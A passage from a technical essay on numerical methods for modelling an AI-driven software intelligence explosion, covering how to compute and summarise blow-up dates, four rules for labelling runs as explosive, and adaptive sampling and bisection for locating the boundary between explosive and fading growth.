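The next check is whether the computed date converges as the steps get smaller. Li and colleagues illustrate their results with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, taken from a 2026 working paper by Chan and colleagues. These values give ε = 0.39. The initial growth rate is 0.154 a month, equivalent to a doubling every 4.5 months, so the formula gives T* = 16.65 months. A program that treats the growth rate as constant during each doubling of A gets 19.0 months. With steps of half a doubling it gets 17.8, and with quarter-doublings 17.2. The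 error roughly halves each time, as expected for this method, and the estimates converge towards T*.

The phrase "doubling time" is also ambiguous. If 4.5 months is the actual length of the first doubling, rather than the doubling time implied by the growth rate on the first day, then the exact blow-up time is 19.0 months. The boundary is at ε = 0 under both readings.

Any program must still stop at some finite A. In *A Priori Adaptive Numerical Methods for Estimating Blow-up Times of Autonomous ODEs*, Hoel and Meo (2026) choose the stopping level so that the remaining time to blow-up is smaller than a given tolerance, and shorten the time steps where an error would most affect the blow-up date. In their analysis, the number of steps grows in proportion to 1/tolerance, while uniform stepping needs more steps, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of 1/tolerance. On a test with up to 511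 linked variables, their method took about half as many steps as uniform stepping, although they could not verify that the test met the conditions of their theorem.

In borderline cases, A has to grow much larger before a run gets close to its blow-up time. For dA/dt = A², a run is within 0.01 of the blow-up time when A reaches 100. For dA/dt = A(log A)², A has to reach about 10^43, and for dA/dt = A(log A)^1.5, about 10^17,000.

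Hoel and Meo assume growth conditions that guarantee a blow-up, and treat deciding whether one happens as a related but separate problem. *Adaptivity and blow-up detection for nonlinear evolution problems* (2015) comes closer to detection, using computed error bounds to choose the time steps. In all three of its experiments, the algorithm appeared to approach the blow-up time without passing it. But convergence toward a date is numerical evidence about the equation as programmed, and an extrapolation from a shorter run can converge on a date even when there is no blow-up.

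If we start the earlier example, dA/dt = A log A, from A = 2^10, the first two doublings take 0.095 and 0.087 time units. If doubling times kept shrinking by the same ratio, they would sum to 1.09 units, and A would blow up at that point. But the ratio rises toward 1, so the predicted blow-up time moves later as the run continues. After 1.39 units, A is only 2^40. A modeller can detect this error by repeating the extrapolation at several levels of A and checking whether the predicted time stays the same.

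### The horizon error

Many simulations have a fixed end date, the horizon T, and the obvious rule is to label a run explosive if it blows up before T. Since T* = 1/(εg₀), this rule labels a run explosive only if

ε > 1/(g₀T)

so the apparent boundary is at 1/(g₀T) instead of zero. The error always goes the same way, putting slow explosions in the finite regime. With g₀ = 0.154 a month and β = 1.01, a five-year horizon puts the boundary at ε = 0.108, or r = 1.11. A ten-year horizon puts it at r = 1.05. Doubling the horizon only halves the error, and bringing the boundary within 0.01 of r = 1 would take a horizon of about 54 years.

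Adaptive sampling does not help here. It would find r = 1.11 with great precision, because that is where the labels change.

The error also depends on the initial speed-up, so it bends the apparent boundary. In the Forethought model without its ceiling, with p = 0.3 and a one-year horizon, the apparent boundary is at r = 1.04 for an initial speed-up of 32 and at r = 2.8 for a speed-up of 2. The true boundary is r = 1 at every initial speed-up. A modeller who saw only the labels might conclude that the initial speed-up helps determine whether growth is explosive, when it only determines how soon.

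Using log A as the clock removes the end date, but a limit on A causes a similar difficulty. When A has grown m-fold, its growth rate is g₀m^ε, so the time left is

1/(εg₀m^ε) = T* × m^(−ε)

Only 1 per cent of T* is left when m^ε = 100, which takes 2/ε orders of magnitude of growth.

| ε | Orders of magnitude before the last 1% of T* | Share of T* left after 6 orders | Share left after 16 orders |
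|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 5 | 0.5% | below 0.001% |
| 0.2 | 10 | 6% | 0.06% |
| 0.05 | 40 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.005 | 400 | 93% | 83% |

Forethought's ceiling of 6 to 16 years of AI progress corresponds to 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of training efficiency, or about 14 to 39 orders in the model's own unit for software. At ε = 0.39, growth would come very close to the singularity before either ceiling stopped it. At ε = 0.05, it would not reach the last 1 per cent of the time to T* even under the most distant ceiling, and with a ceiling 6 orders away it would stop about halfway to T*. The equation without a ceiling still has a singularity at ε = 0.05, but it is a poor guide to what the run does.

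The last row of the table also gives a reason not to compute A directly. Ordinary computer arithmetic overflows after 308 orders of magnitude, long before a run with ε = 0.005 gets close to its blow-up time.

### Four labelling rules and their errors

A rule that labels runs as explosive can produce false positives and false negatives, and identifying either requires a definition of explosive. In the table, a run counts as explosive if the model without a ceiling has a singularity.

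| A run is explosive if | Explosive runs it misses | Other runs it lets in |
|---|---|---|
| It blows up before a horizon | Those with ε below 1/(g₀T) | Finite growth that overflows, if overflow counts as blow-up |
| Its growth rate rises | Those that slow down before they accelerate, if the test comes too early | Double-exponential growth, and growth that accelerates only for a while |
| A multiplies by a set factor within a year | Those that start slowly | Fading runs that start fast |
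| Its peak growth rate passes a threshold | Those cut off before they reach it | Fading runs that start above it |

**Blow-up before a horizon** also can't usefully classify runs in a model with a ceiling or a fixed deployment delay, because no run in such a model reaches infinity in finite time.

Testing for **a rising growth rate** gives exactly the right boundary in the power-law model, with no horizon and no dependence on g₀. The test needs an accurate solver. At ε = 0.005, tenfold growth in A raises the growth rate by only 1.2 per cent, so a larger numerical error could reverse the label. The test can also give the wrong label when the equation changes over time. Polyanin and Shingareva study dA/dt = A²(b − t), where A starts at 1 and blows up if and only if b is at least √2. At b = 1.42, A blows up at t = 1.29. At b = 1.38 the growth rate also rises at first, but A peaks at about 21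 and then declines. At b = 1.414, A peaks at about 3,300. This equation is a good test for a labelling program because its boundary is known exactly.

Random runs are harder still, because a modeller sees the growth rate only through irregular jumps. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements it takes to tell accelerating progress from steady progress with a 5 per cent error rate, when the starting pace and the size of the acceleration are known. With ε = 0.39 and improvements of 1 per cent each, it takes 130 improvements, which arrive in 6.6 months on average, about ten months before the blow-up. If each improvement doubles A, it takes nine, and by then only 1.7 months remain on average. Halving a small ε raises the required number by about 60 per cent. If ε could be any positive number, no fixed number of improvements is enough to guarantee a useful error rate.

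**A multiple within a year** can always be computed, with or without a ceiling, but as with Forethought's cut-offs, the label depends on both the starting pace and the acceleration. In the power-law model, A after time t is A₀(1 − εg₀t)^(−1/ε). With g₀ = 0.154 a month, A grows about sixfold in the first year at ε = 0 and 26-fold at ε = 0.39. A tenfold threshold would put the boundary at r = 1.2. If g₀ were 0.192 a month, steady exponential growth would also reach the threshold, and if g₀ were any higher, so would some fading runs.

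The length of the window also matters. In Forethought's simulations, 57 per cent of runs fit at least three years of progress into one year, but only 41 per cent fit it into four months.

**Peak growth above a threshold** is the simplest rule to apply to a finished run. In the power-law model with no ceiling and no horizon, every run with positive ε eventually passes any threshold. If the threshold is a tenfold rise in the growth rate, A has to grow by 1/ε orders of magnitude. That is less than three at ε = 0.39 but 20 at ε = 0.05, so a run can easily hit a ceiling or the horizon before it reaches the threshold. Chan and colleagues use a tenfold acceleration as their milestone, which can be dated whether or not a singularity follows. They get a time of about 17 months by adding up nine doublings, each 0.76 times as long as the one before.

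A peak can be unrealistically brief, like the shortest doublings in the Forethought model. Averaging growth over a month or a quarter avoids this problem but makes the result depend on the calendar again.

Each rule suits a different question, so it is better to save the time and growth rate at every doubling of A than to save only a label. Any of the four rules can then be applied without rerunning the model.

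## How should outputs that go to infinity be summarised?

A study may contain thousands of runs, each at a different parameter setting, which modellers usually summarise with an average. When some runs reach infinity, the average may be infinite too, or may depend mostly on when the modeller stopped computing.

The average of A at a fixed date is the first summary to fail, because it is infinite if even one run has blown up by that date. Random timing makes this worse. Li and colleagues model progress as separate "ideas" that arrive at random moments and each multiply software quality by a fixed factor. If each idea adds 1 per cent and ε is 0.39, the chance of a blow-up within a year is about 1 in 8 trillion, yet the means of A and log A after a year are both infinite. The average of a million simulated runs would look ordinary even though the true mean is infinite.

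### The mean blow-up date

Averaging the dates looks safer, because every run with positive ε blows up at a finite T*. But in the power-law model T* = 1/(εg₀), so T* is later than t exactly when ε lies between 0 and 1/(g₀t). Let π be the probability density that the modeller assigns to ε, known as the prior. When t is large, this strip of values is so narrow that the density across it is nearly constant at π(0). Therefore

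P(T* > t, given ε > 0) ≈ π(0) / (g₀ t P(ε > 0))

Doubling t only halves the chance that the blow-up date T* is later than t, so P(T* > t) falls like 1/t. Because T* is positive, its mean is the total area under this curve, and the area up to t grows without limit, like log t. The mean blow-up date is therefore infinite, even though every run blows up at a finite date.

The argument holds as long as the prior has some density at ε = 0. If the prior stops at ε = 0.01, the mean is finite, but its value depends on where the modeller put the cut. The evidence doesn't justify leaving a gap around the boundary. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, counted published papers as the research input and got central estimates of r above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, with wide ranges that include 1. The inputs to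 their second method, which uses the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing power, give a value of about 0.96. If experiments need computing power that stays fixed, their simplest correction divides all these estimates by three.

Li and colleagues work through one such prior. They take a 90 per cent interval for r of 0.727 to 2.094 from Chan and colleagues' GovAI working paper, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), and fit a log-normal distribution to it. They hold β at 1.01 and the initial growth rate at 0.154 a month. Given that r is above 1, the median blow-up time is 17.3 months, with a 15 per cent chance that it exceeds five years and a 7.4 per cent chance that it exceeds ten. The constant in the 1/t formula is 8.67 months, so the formula gives 14.5 and 7.2 per cent, which is already close. Li and colleagues describe the prior as an illustration, not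 a forecast.

Because the blow-up dates from this prior have a 1/t tail, their average tends to rise as the sample grows. The typical average of n runs increases in proportion to log n, and each tenfold increase in the number of runs adds about 20 months.

Reporting the date from one central run avoids the infinite mean but hides the spread. A run at the prior's mean value of r, about 1.30, blows up after 21 months, yet one explosive run in seven takes more than five years. Davidson and colleagues report a single date of this kind when they say that their calibrated simulation reaches a singularity "within six years". Li and colleagues recall another from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and two co-authors fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population and dated the singularity to Friday 13 November 2026.

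### Chance in when ideas arrive

A blow-up date can be uncertain because nobody knows ε, or because ideas arrive at random even when ε is known. The distribution of dates has very different tails in these two cases.

In the random model of Li and colleagues, the wait for each idea follows an exponential distribution. If every idea doubles A and ε is 0.39, the first wait averages 4.5 months, and each later wait averages 0.76 times the one before. The blow-up time is the sum of all the waits and has a mean of 19.0 months. Li and colleagues give its exact distribution. For large t, the chance of a blow-up after t months falls in proportion to e^(−t/4.5). This is the same rate as for the first wait, because one very long first wait is enough to make the blow-up very late.

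With doubling-sized ideas and r known to be 1.386, the chance that the blow-up takes more than five years is about 1 in 7,000, compared with 15 per cent when r is uncertain. The chance that it takes more than ten years is about 1 in 4 billion, compared with 7.4 per cent. Li and colleagues also prove that combining the two kinds of uncertainty leaves the constant in the 1/t tail unchanged.

Chance still matters in the middle of the distribution, especially when progress comes in a few big jumps.

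| Each idea multiplies A by | Mean blow-up time (months) | Range from 5th to 95th percentile (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 |
| 1.1 | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 |
| 2 | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 |

For a random model, a modeller can average the blow-up dates of repeated runs at one explosive setting, since that mean is finite, but the mean across settings is still infinite. It is better to estimate the mean at each setting from enough repeated runs, then describe the spread across settings with quantiles.

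Li and colleagues add that the time left before the blow-up, measured in units of the current expected doubling time, has the same distribution at every moment, so waiting does not make it relatively easier to predict. For doubling-sized ideas at ε = 0.39, its mean is 4.2 doubling times and its 5th percentile is 2.1. Someone who needs twelve months to prepare, and wants a 95 per cent chance of finishing before the blow-up, must start while the expected doubling time is at least 5.6 months. In the example, the expected doubling time starts at 4.5 months, so even someone who began preparing on the first day would have less than a 95 per cent chance of finishing in time.

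### Summaries that stay finite

Quantiles work if the modeller counts "never" as infinity and sorts it after every finite date. About 74 per cent of the prior used by Li and colleagues lies above r = 1, where runs explode, so the median over all runs is finite, at 27 months. The 70th percentile is 12.6 years, the 74th is about 165 years, and the 75th is infinite. Quantiles just below the share of runs that explode are therefore very sensitive to the prior. A sensible report gives the lower quantiles together with that share, because the median alone doesn't show that about a quarter of runs never explode.

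Quantiles also work when some runs reach the horizon without blowing up. Such a run is **censored**, meaning we know only that its blow-up date is later than the horizon. Dropping censored runs biases the answer toward early dates because it removes the slow explosions. The table applies several horizons to the same prior.

| Horizon | Runs that blow up in time | Mean date of those runs | Median date of those runs | Median date of all runs |
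|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 63% | 19 months | 15 months | 27 months |
| 10 years | 69% | 24 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 50 years | 73% | 37 months | 17 months | 27 months |
| none | 74% | infinite | 17 months | 27 months |

The last column doesn't change, because the survivors all come later than the median of all runs, and how much later doesn't affect it.

A **survival curve** shows the same information for every date by plotting the share of runs that are still finite. If all runs share one horizon, the modeller simply counts them. If they stop at different dates, the standard method is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. It starts at 1 and, at each blow-up date, is multiplied by the fraction of runs still being simulated that get past that date. This method assumes that a run's stopping date is unrelated to how close the run was to blowing up. A cap on A breaks that assumption, because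 a run hits the cap when it is about to blow up, and treating it as censored makes the curve too high. The modeller should instead continue the run with log A as its clock, or estimate the time left and add it to the stopping date.

A survival curve does not distinguish runs that will blow up after its horizon from runs that never will. Out of 1,000 runs from this prior, about 368 are still finite after five years. Of these, 111 will blow up later and 257 never will.

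The **time to a stated multiple**, such as a millionfold rise in A, is finite on both sides of the boundary and changes smoothly across it, so it can't be used to locate the boundary. At the same initial growth rate, a millionfold rise takes 65 months at ε = 0.05, 90 months at ε = 0, and 129 months at ε = −0.05. The mean time is still a poor summary. Under the prior above, the median is 26 months but the mean is about 25 years, mostly because of the few fading runs that take more than a century. If a model has a ceiling below the stated multiple, the time is infinite again, and the modeller has to return to quantiles.

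Forethought reports the **share of runs past a threshold**. A share is always between 0 and 1, so no single run can dominate it, but it gives the same weight to a run that barely passes as to one that passes by a factor of a thousand. Plotting the share against the threshold recovers most of that information. In Forethought's results, 57 per cent of runs have at least three years of progress in one year, and 18 per cent have at least ten. The curve has to reach zero by sixteen years, because the model never places its ceiling further away than that. Forethought notes that thirty years of progress in one year would take a ceiling 30 orders of magnitude away, or a major paradigm shift. The upper end of such a curve depends on the input ranges as much as on the feedback loop.

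The **peak growth rate** is infinite for an explosive run without a ceiling. If a ceiling stops the power-law model after m-fold growth, the peak is g₀m^ε, which depends on both the strength of the feedback (ε) and the room for growth (m). The peak is about 220 times the initial rate when ε is 0.39 and the ceiling is six orders of magnitude away, and also when ε is 0.195 and the ceiling is twelve orders away. The logarithm of the peak is easier to compare across runs but has the same ambiguity.

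**Bounded transforms** map outputs, including infinite ones, to a finite range so they can be averaged. For example, A/(1 + A) maps an infinite A to 1. But if A starts at 1, a hundredfold rise already gives 0.99 and a millionfold rise gives 0.999999, so a large finite run and a singularity have almost the same effect on the average. Replacing the 1 in the denominator with a larger constant K moves the sensitive range to values of A near K.

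For dates, the natural bounded transform is 1/T*, with "never" counted as zero. In the power-law model this equals εg₀ for explosive runs, so its average is finite. Under the same prior the average is 0.053 a month, which corresponds to a date of 19 months. This average gives the most weight to the fastest runs, which are the least trustworthy. Ho and Whitfill point out that the standard research equation has no hard limit on parallel work, so under it a huge number of AI researchers can produce almost any amount of progress almost immediately.

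### A quantity that is zero at the boundary

Another weakness of averaging 1/T* is that every fading run scores exactly zero, whether ε is −0.001 or −1. A quantity that keeps falling on the fading side would be better. For the power law, the reciprocal of the growth rate gives such a quantity.

The growth rate is g = g₀(A/A₀)^ε, so 1/g = (1/g₀)(A/A₀)^(−ε). Since A grows at the proportional rate g, 1/g changes at the proportional rate −εg. Multiplying that by 1/g itself gives

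d(1/g)/dt = −ε, and so 1/g = 1/g₀ − εt

1/g is a straight line when plotted against time. If ε is positive, the line slopes down and reaches zero at t = 1/(εg₀), which is T*. If ε is zero, the line is flat. If ε is negative, the line slopes up and reaches zero only when extended into the past. As ε falls through zero, the crossing date jumps from far in the future to far in the past, but the slope changes smoothly.

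Doubling times carry the same information, because the doubling time implied by the current growth rate is 0.693/g. Its slope is −0.693ε. A modeller who has saved the dates of successive doublings can skip the growth rates and use the lengths D₁ and D₂ of any two neighbouring doublings:

ε = log₂(D₁/D₂)

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and the second takes 3.43, ε is 0.39. The sign of ε is enough to identify the run's regime, but calculating r from ε also requires β, since r = 1 + ε/β.

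This makes short runs useful near the boundary. In the earlier example with ε = 0.005, where blow-up is about 290 years away, the first two doublings take two years. Their lengths differ by about a third of one per cent, so the solver's error must be smaller than that. The slope also has a finite average under any reasonable prior, but the date computed from the average slope is not the average date.

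The formula holds only as long as the power law does. A ceiling bends the line upward. In the Forethought model at its median inputs, the first two doublings give ε = 0.05, and extending the line from them predicts a blow-up after about 11 months. But the doublings stop getting shorter after less than five months, when r has fallen to 1, and then lengthen until software reaches the ceiling. The early slope correctly shows that growth accelerates at first, but not how long the acceleration lasts.

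Delays can mislead in both directions. Suppose software was constant before the start of a run in Li and colleagues' delayed model. Research labour is then also constant for an initial interval as long as the delay. Ideas keep getting harder to find during this interval, so 1/g rises with a slope of exactly β. A modeller who used only this interval would estimate ε = −β, which is −1.01 in the paper's example, and classify the run as deep in the fading regime whatever the value of r.

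Later the error reverses. Once growth becomes double-exponential, doubling times shrink toward zero and the slope of 1/g is negative, but there is no singularity because the generation time that Ord describes stays fixed. A plot of 1/g can expose the problem because the curve flattens as it falls, so each extrapolation to zero lands later than the last. With a three-month delay and r = 1.386, the forecast singularity settles at about nine months away and stays there.

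Random timing makes the slope hard to estimate. With doubling-sized ideas and ε = 0.39, the second doubling is shorter than the first in only 57 per cent of runs, so a single pair of doublings is hardly better than a coin toss. In a simulation, averaging the length of each doubling over repeated runs at the same setting before taking the ratio reduces this noise, but real AI progress has only one history. GovAI wants regulators to make frontier AI companies report the pace of progress, but an estimate of ε from those reports could use only the doublings that had happened so far.

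## How many runs does it take to locate a boundary?

Once a rule labels every run, bisection (described in the opening section) can locate a boundary in very few runs if there is one parameter, one crossing and no randomness. Each run halves the interval that contains the boundary, so shrinking an interval from width W to width w takes log₂(W/w) runs.

Castro and Nowak's *Active Sensing and Learning* compares bisection with a grid chosen in advance. After n runs, bisection places the boundary to within 2^−(n+1) of the range in the worst case, and an evenly spaced grid places it to within 1/(2(n+1)). With six runs, the worst-case errors are 1/128 and 1/14 of the range, and the grid would need 63 runs to match bisection. No method that sees only labels can beat bisection in the worst case, because each run answers one yes-or-no question.

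### A boundary found by hand

The doubling-time recursion from Forethought makes a good exercise. To keep the arithmetic short, drop the ceiling, so that r stays constant, and set p at its median of 0.3. With an initial speed-up of f, the first doubling takes 3/f months, and each later one takes q times as long as the one before, where q = 2^(p(1/r − 1)). The first 24 doublings then take

(3/f) × (1 − q^24)/(1 − q) months

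At r = 1, where q = 1, the total is 24 × 3/f. A run counts as fast if the total is at most 12 months, and slow otherwise. A fast run matches Forethought's outcome of three years of AI progress in one year, with the year starting on the first day.

Suppose f = 4, so the first doubling takes 0.75 months, and we search for the boundary value of r within Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6. The 24 doublings take about 300 years at r = 0.4 and 5.2 months at r = 3.6. These two runs get different labels, so the boundary lies between those values of r.

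| Run | r | Months for 24 doublings | Label | Interval left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 7.0 | fast | 0.4 to 2.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 12.4 | slow | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 8.5 | fast | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 9.9 | fast | 1.2 to 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 10.9 | fast | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| 6 | 1.25 | 11.6 | fast | 1.20 to 1.25 |

The formula puts the boundary at 1.226. Repeating the procedure at other speed-ups gives a different answer each time.

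| f | First doubling | Interval after six runs | Boundary from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 months | 2.55 to 2.60 | 2.56 |
| 4 | 0.75 months | 1.20 to 1.25 | 1.23 |
| 8 | 11 days | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 16 | 6 days | 0.70 to 0.75 | 0.74 |

The boundary of this practical outcome crosses r = 1 only at f = 6, where 24 equal doublings of half a month take exactly a year. At other values of f the two boundaries differ, in both directions, as they did in the model with a ceiling. With f = 2 and r = 2, software reaches infinity after 15.2 months, but the run counts as slow because its first 24 doublings take 13.9 months.

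The choice of twelve-month window also affects where the boundary falls. If any twelve months could count, every run with r above 1 would eventually qualify, because this version has no ceiling. The boundary would then follow r = 1 for speed-ups below 6 and the curve in the table for speed-ups above 6.

Recording only a label for each run also discards how far the run was from the limit. The run at r = 1.2 missed the limit by only 0.4 months and the run at r = 2.0 beat it by 5, which suggests a boundary much nearer 1.2. A straight line through those two results crosses 12 months at r = 1.26. A run there takes 11.4 months, and a line through the two closest results crosses at 1.227. This estimate uses three runs and has an error of about 0.002, whereas three steps of bisection leave an interval 0.4 wide. Surrogates extend this method to several parameters, as long as the output changes smoothly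 across the boundary.

The shortcut from the model with a ceiling is even quicker, because one run at each r gives the critical speed-up. It fails in Forethought's gradual-boost variant because the speed-up builds over five years while software is already improving. In that variant, a modeller would have to search over f as well.

### More parameters

With two parameters, the boundary is a curve, and a modeller can bisect along one parameter at several fixed values of the other. The four searches above did this with 24 runs, plus checks at the ends. *An Adaptive Strategy for Active Learning with Smooth Decision Boundary* (2017) describes the general method, which it credits to Castro. The method divides the range of all parameters but one into cells, finds where one line in each cell crosses the boundary, and assumes that the crossing hardly moves within the cell.

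That assumption works only if the cells are small enough that the boundary bends little within each one. At f = 3 the true boundary is at r = 1.51, but a straight line between the results for f = 2 and f = 4 puts it at about 1.9.

Suppose every parameter ranges from 0 to 1 and the boundary must be located to a spacing of 0.05. A full grid then has 20 settings per parameter. Along a line of 20 settings, the boundary has 21 possible positions, including the cases where all the labels agree, and five runs are enough to identify the right one.

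| Parameters | Runs on a full grid | Runs by bisection along lines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 5 |
| 2 | 400 | 100 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 4 | 160,000 | 40,000 |
| 6 | 64 million | 16 million |

Bisection reduces the number of runs by a factor of four in every row. That factor rises to about 14 at a spacing of 0.01 and 100 at 0.001, but it doesn't change with more parameters, because each new parameter multiplies both columns by 20.

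Locating a boundary in high dimensions still takes many runs because the boundary itself is large. With four parameters it is a three-dimensional surface, and describing it at this spacing means giving its position on 8,000 lines. Knowing roughly where it lies helps only a little. Even if the crossing never moves by more than one step between neighbouring lines, so that two runs per line are enough, the total is about 16,000 runs.

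### When one run settles many others

A modeller can skip runs whose outcomes follow from earlier ones. In the worked example, raising f or r never turns a fast run slow. The run at f = 4 and r = 1.2 is slow, so every run with f up to 4 and r up to 1.2 is also slow. The run at f = 8 and r = 0.9 is fast, so every run with f at least 8 and r at least 0.9 is also fast. On logarithmic scales, these two runs determine the outcome for 44 per cent of Forethought's range for the two inputs.

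*Adaptive Grid Designs for Classifying Monotonic Binary Deterministic Computer Simulations* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a search method based on this principle. The method moves from a coarse grid to finer ones, skipping points whose labels are already implied by earlier runs. At each step, it runs the point that would settle the most other labels in the worst case. In a two-parameter illustration, 16 runs gave the same information as running all 81 grid points. Seven runs would have been enough if the right points had been known in advance.

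One study's main application of adaptive sampling is a simulation of a sphere hitting a sheet of ice. The three parameters are the sphere's speed and the ice's thickness and stiffness. One run takes nearly ten hours on 120 processor cores. The adaptive design needed 29 runs, or about 12 days, to provide as much information as a 125-run grid would have provided in nearly two months.

The benefit of using monotonicity shrinks as the number of parameters grows, because the result at one setting can help predict the result at another only if one is at least as high as the other in every parameter. Bai and colleagues found that such pairs make up 60 per cent of all pairs in a two-parameter grid of 81 points, but only 26 per cent in a five-parameter grid of 243. In their tests, the method beat adaptive searches that ignore monotonicity when there were two to four parameters, but not when there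 were more.

Growth models don't always meet the condition either. In the worked example, raising p speeds up a run with r above 1 and slows one with r below 1. A modeller who adds p to the search has to split the space at r = 1 and treat the two parts separately.

### What theory proves

*Faster Rates in Regression via Active Learning* (Castro, Willett and Nowak) studies noisy outputs that are constant within each region and jump at the boundary. Its measure of error amounts to the share of parameter space placed on the wrong side of the boundary. With n runs and d parameters, the best error that a fixed design can guarantee shrinks like n^(−1/d). No adaptive design can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/(d−1)), where d−1 is the dimension of the boundary.

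Castro and colleagues also prove that adaptive sampling gives no faster rate if the output is equally smooth everywhere. A modeller who wants to predict the output at every setting, rather than locate a boundary, gains little from adaptive sampling.

Their own method uses half the runs for an even preview of the whole space, then the other half in the cells where the preview seems to show a boundary. With two parameters and n runs, the error shrinks roughly like n^(−2/3), compared with n^(−1/2) for a fixed design and n^(−1) for the theoretical best. Adding more steps closes most of the gap to the theoretical best. If the preview misses part of the boundary, the second step never samples there. For d parameters, the preview therefore uses d + 1 partitions of the space, each slightly shifted, so that a piece of boundary lying along the edge of a cell in one partition shows up in another.

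In *The Sample Complexity of Level Set Approximation*, Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz (2020) look for a set that contains every setting where the model's output equals the threshold, and other settings only if the output there is within ε of it. Their method divides the space into cubes, runs the model in each cube, and discards the cubes whose outputs are too far from the threshold for the boundary to pass through. It then splits each remaining cube into cubes with sides half as long and repeats. In the worst case, the number of runs grows at the same rate as on a uniform grid as ε shrinks.

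The difficult case is an output that is at the threshold everywhere except, possibly, in one small bump. Ruling out the bump requires searching the whole parameter space, so the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of parameters, d. For better-behaved outputs, including convex ones, it grows exponentially with d − 1 instead.

### A grid that refines itself

Croci, Haji-Ali and Powell (2025), in *An Adaptive Sampling Algorithm for Level-set Approximation*, design a method that also copes with noisy runs. It starts by refining the grid evenly everywhere, for about a third of the planned levels under their recommended settings. From then on it treats each cell separately:

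1. Run the model at a few points in the cell, such as its corners.
2. Fit a simple function to the results.
3. Divide the smallest distance between that function and the threshold by the error expected for a cell of that size.
4. Split the cell if the ratio is below a limit that depends on the level, and leave it alone otherwise.

If the output is smooth, the expected error of the fit falls with the square of the cell's width. When each result is an average of random runs, the modeller needs the random error to fall just as fast. The error of a Monte Carlo average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of repeats, so halving a cell's width takes 16 times as many repeats at each point.

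Let ε now be the volume that the method misclassifies. Under these assumptions, the number of runs needed without noise grows like ε^(−(d−1)/2) for the adaptive grid and ε^(−d/2) for a uniform one. With noise, the exponents are −(d+3)/2 for the adaptive grid and −(d+4)/2 for the uniform one. The table shows the factor by which the number of runs must grow to halve ε, both for these grids and for methods that use only labels.

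| What the search uses | Design | 2 parameters | 4 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | fixed | 4 | 16 |
| Labels only | adaptive | 2 | 8 |
| Smooth output, no noise | uniform grid | 2 | 4 |
| Smooth output, no noise | adaptive grid | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Smooth output, noisy runs | uniform grid | 8 | 16 |
| Smooth output, noisy runs | adaptive grid | 5.7 | 11.3 |

With four parameters, using the model's output instead of its regime label reduces the number of runs more than choosing the runs adaptively does. Noise multiplies every factor by four, which cancels the whole reduction from using the output. These rates apply at high accuracy and leave out constant factors that may matter more in a small study.

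Croci and colleagues test the method on two formulas with complicated boundaries, in two and three dimensions, and on a simulated beam made of a material of uncertain stiffness. The beam's two parameters are its shape and the force on it, and the boundary is where it has a 5 per cent probability of bending too far. The measured amount of computation grew at the predicted rate in all three tests. A growth model with random timing could use the same set-up, with the boundary placed where a given share of runs is fast.

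The proof assumes that the output never changes faster than some fixed rate. A blow-up date violates this assumption because it goes to infinity at the boundary.

### Where plain bisection fails

Bisection needs the two ends of the interval to have different labels. Suppose an AI developer divides a fixed stock of chips between running AI researchers and running experiments, that both uses matter equally, as in Forethought's median case, and that an even split gives a speed-up of 5. If a share s goes to experiments, the speed-up is 5 × (4s(1 − s))^0.3. At r = 1.2 a run needs a speed-up of about 4.1 to be fast, so it is fast only when s is between about 16 and 84 per cent. Both ends of the range are slow, so bisection cannot start from them.

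Three crossings are more dangerous than two because the ends of the interval then have different labels, so bisection converges on one crossing without revealing the other two.

The usual way to avoid missing a region is to run a coarse scan before the search. An evenly spaced scan over d parameters needs about (1/w)^d runs to guarantee hitting a cube-shaped region that spans a fraction w of each parameter's range. For w = 1/5, that is 5 runs with one parameter and 625 with four. With fewer runs, the search may miss regions of that size.

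Some methods drop the assumption that each line crosses the boundary once. *S2* (2015) calls that assumption unrealistic and presents an algorithm that achieves nearly the best possible rate without it. Beji et al. (2026), in *Phase Boundary of a Stochastic Watts-Threshold SIS Model on Random Networks*, locate the boundary between an infection dying out and persisting in a three-parameter epidemic model. They link neighbouring runs into a mesh of triangles, add runs at every edge that joins a run where the infection died out to one where it persisted, then rebuild the mesh and repeat. The method works for a boundary of any shape, but the starting grid must place at least one run in each separate region.

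Randomness causes a different kind of failure. If one label in ten is wrong, six steps of bisection are all correct only 53 per cent of the time, and one early mistake permanently excludes the boundary from the search.

Probabilistic bisection, which Castro and Nowak explain in detail, keeps a probability distribution for the position of the boundary, puts each run at the median, and updates the distribution by Bayes' rule, so it never discards an interval completely. In the worked example, a first run at r = 2.0 labelled fast would leave a 90 per cent chance that the boundary is below 2.0. The next run would go to r = 1.29, compared with 1.2 in plain bisection. For a close variant, Castro and Nowak prove that when one label in ten is wrong, the average error after n runs is at most 2 × 0.8^(n/2) of the range. By that bound, which they describe as loose, 50 runs guarantee the accuracy that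 six noise-free runs provide.

Assuming a constant error rate is optimistic, however, because a random run close to the boundary falls on either side about equally often. *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation* (2016) finds that the error of an extended version of the method shrinks at almost the rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of runs. At that rate, ten times the accuracy takes about a hundred times as many runs.

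Suppose each doubling in the worked example takes a random time with the same average as before, as in the random model of Li and colleagues. At f = 4 and r = 1.25, the average total is 11.6 months, with a standard deviation of 2.5 months between runs. Reducing the standard error of the average to half its distance from the 12-month limit takes about 170 runs at that one setting.

### When the saving is worth having

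Each run of the worked example evaluates a single formula, which takes a computer about a microsecond. A run of a larger model can take seconds or hours. The table multiplies the earlier run counts for a spacing of 0.05 by the time per run, assuming the runs are done one at a time.

| Time per run | 2 parameters, grid | 2 parameters, bisection | 4 parameters, grid | 4 parameters, bisection |
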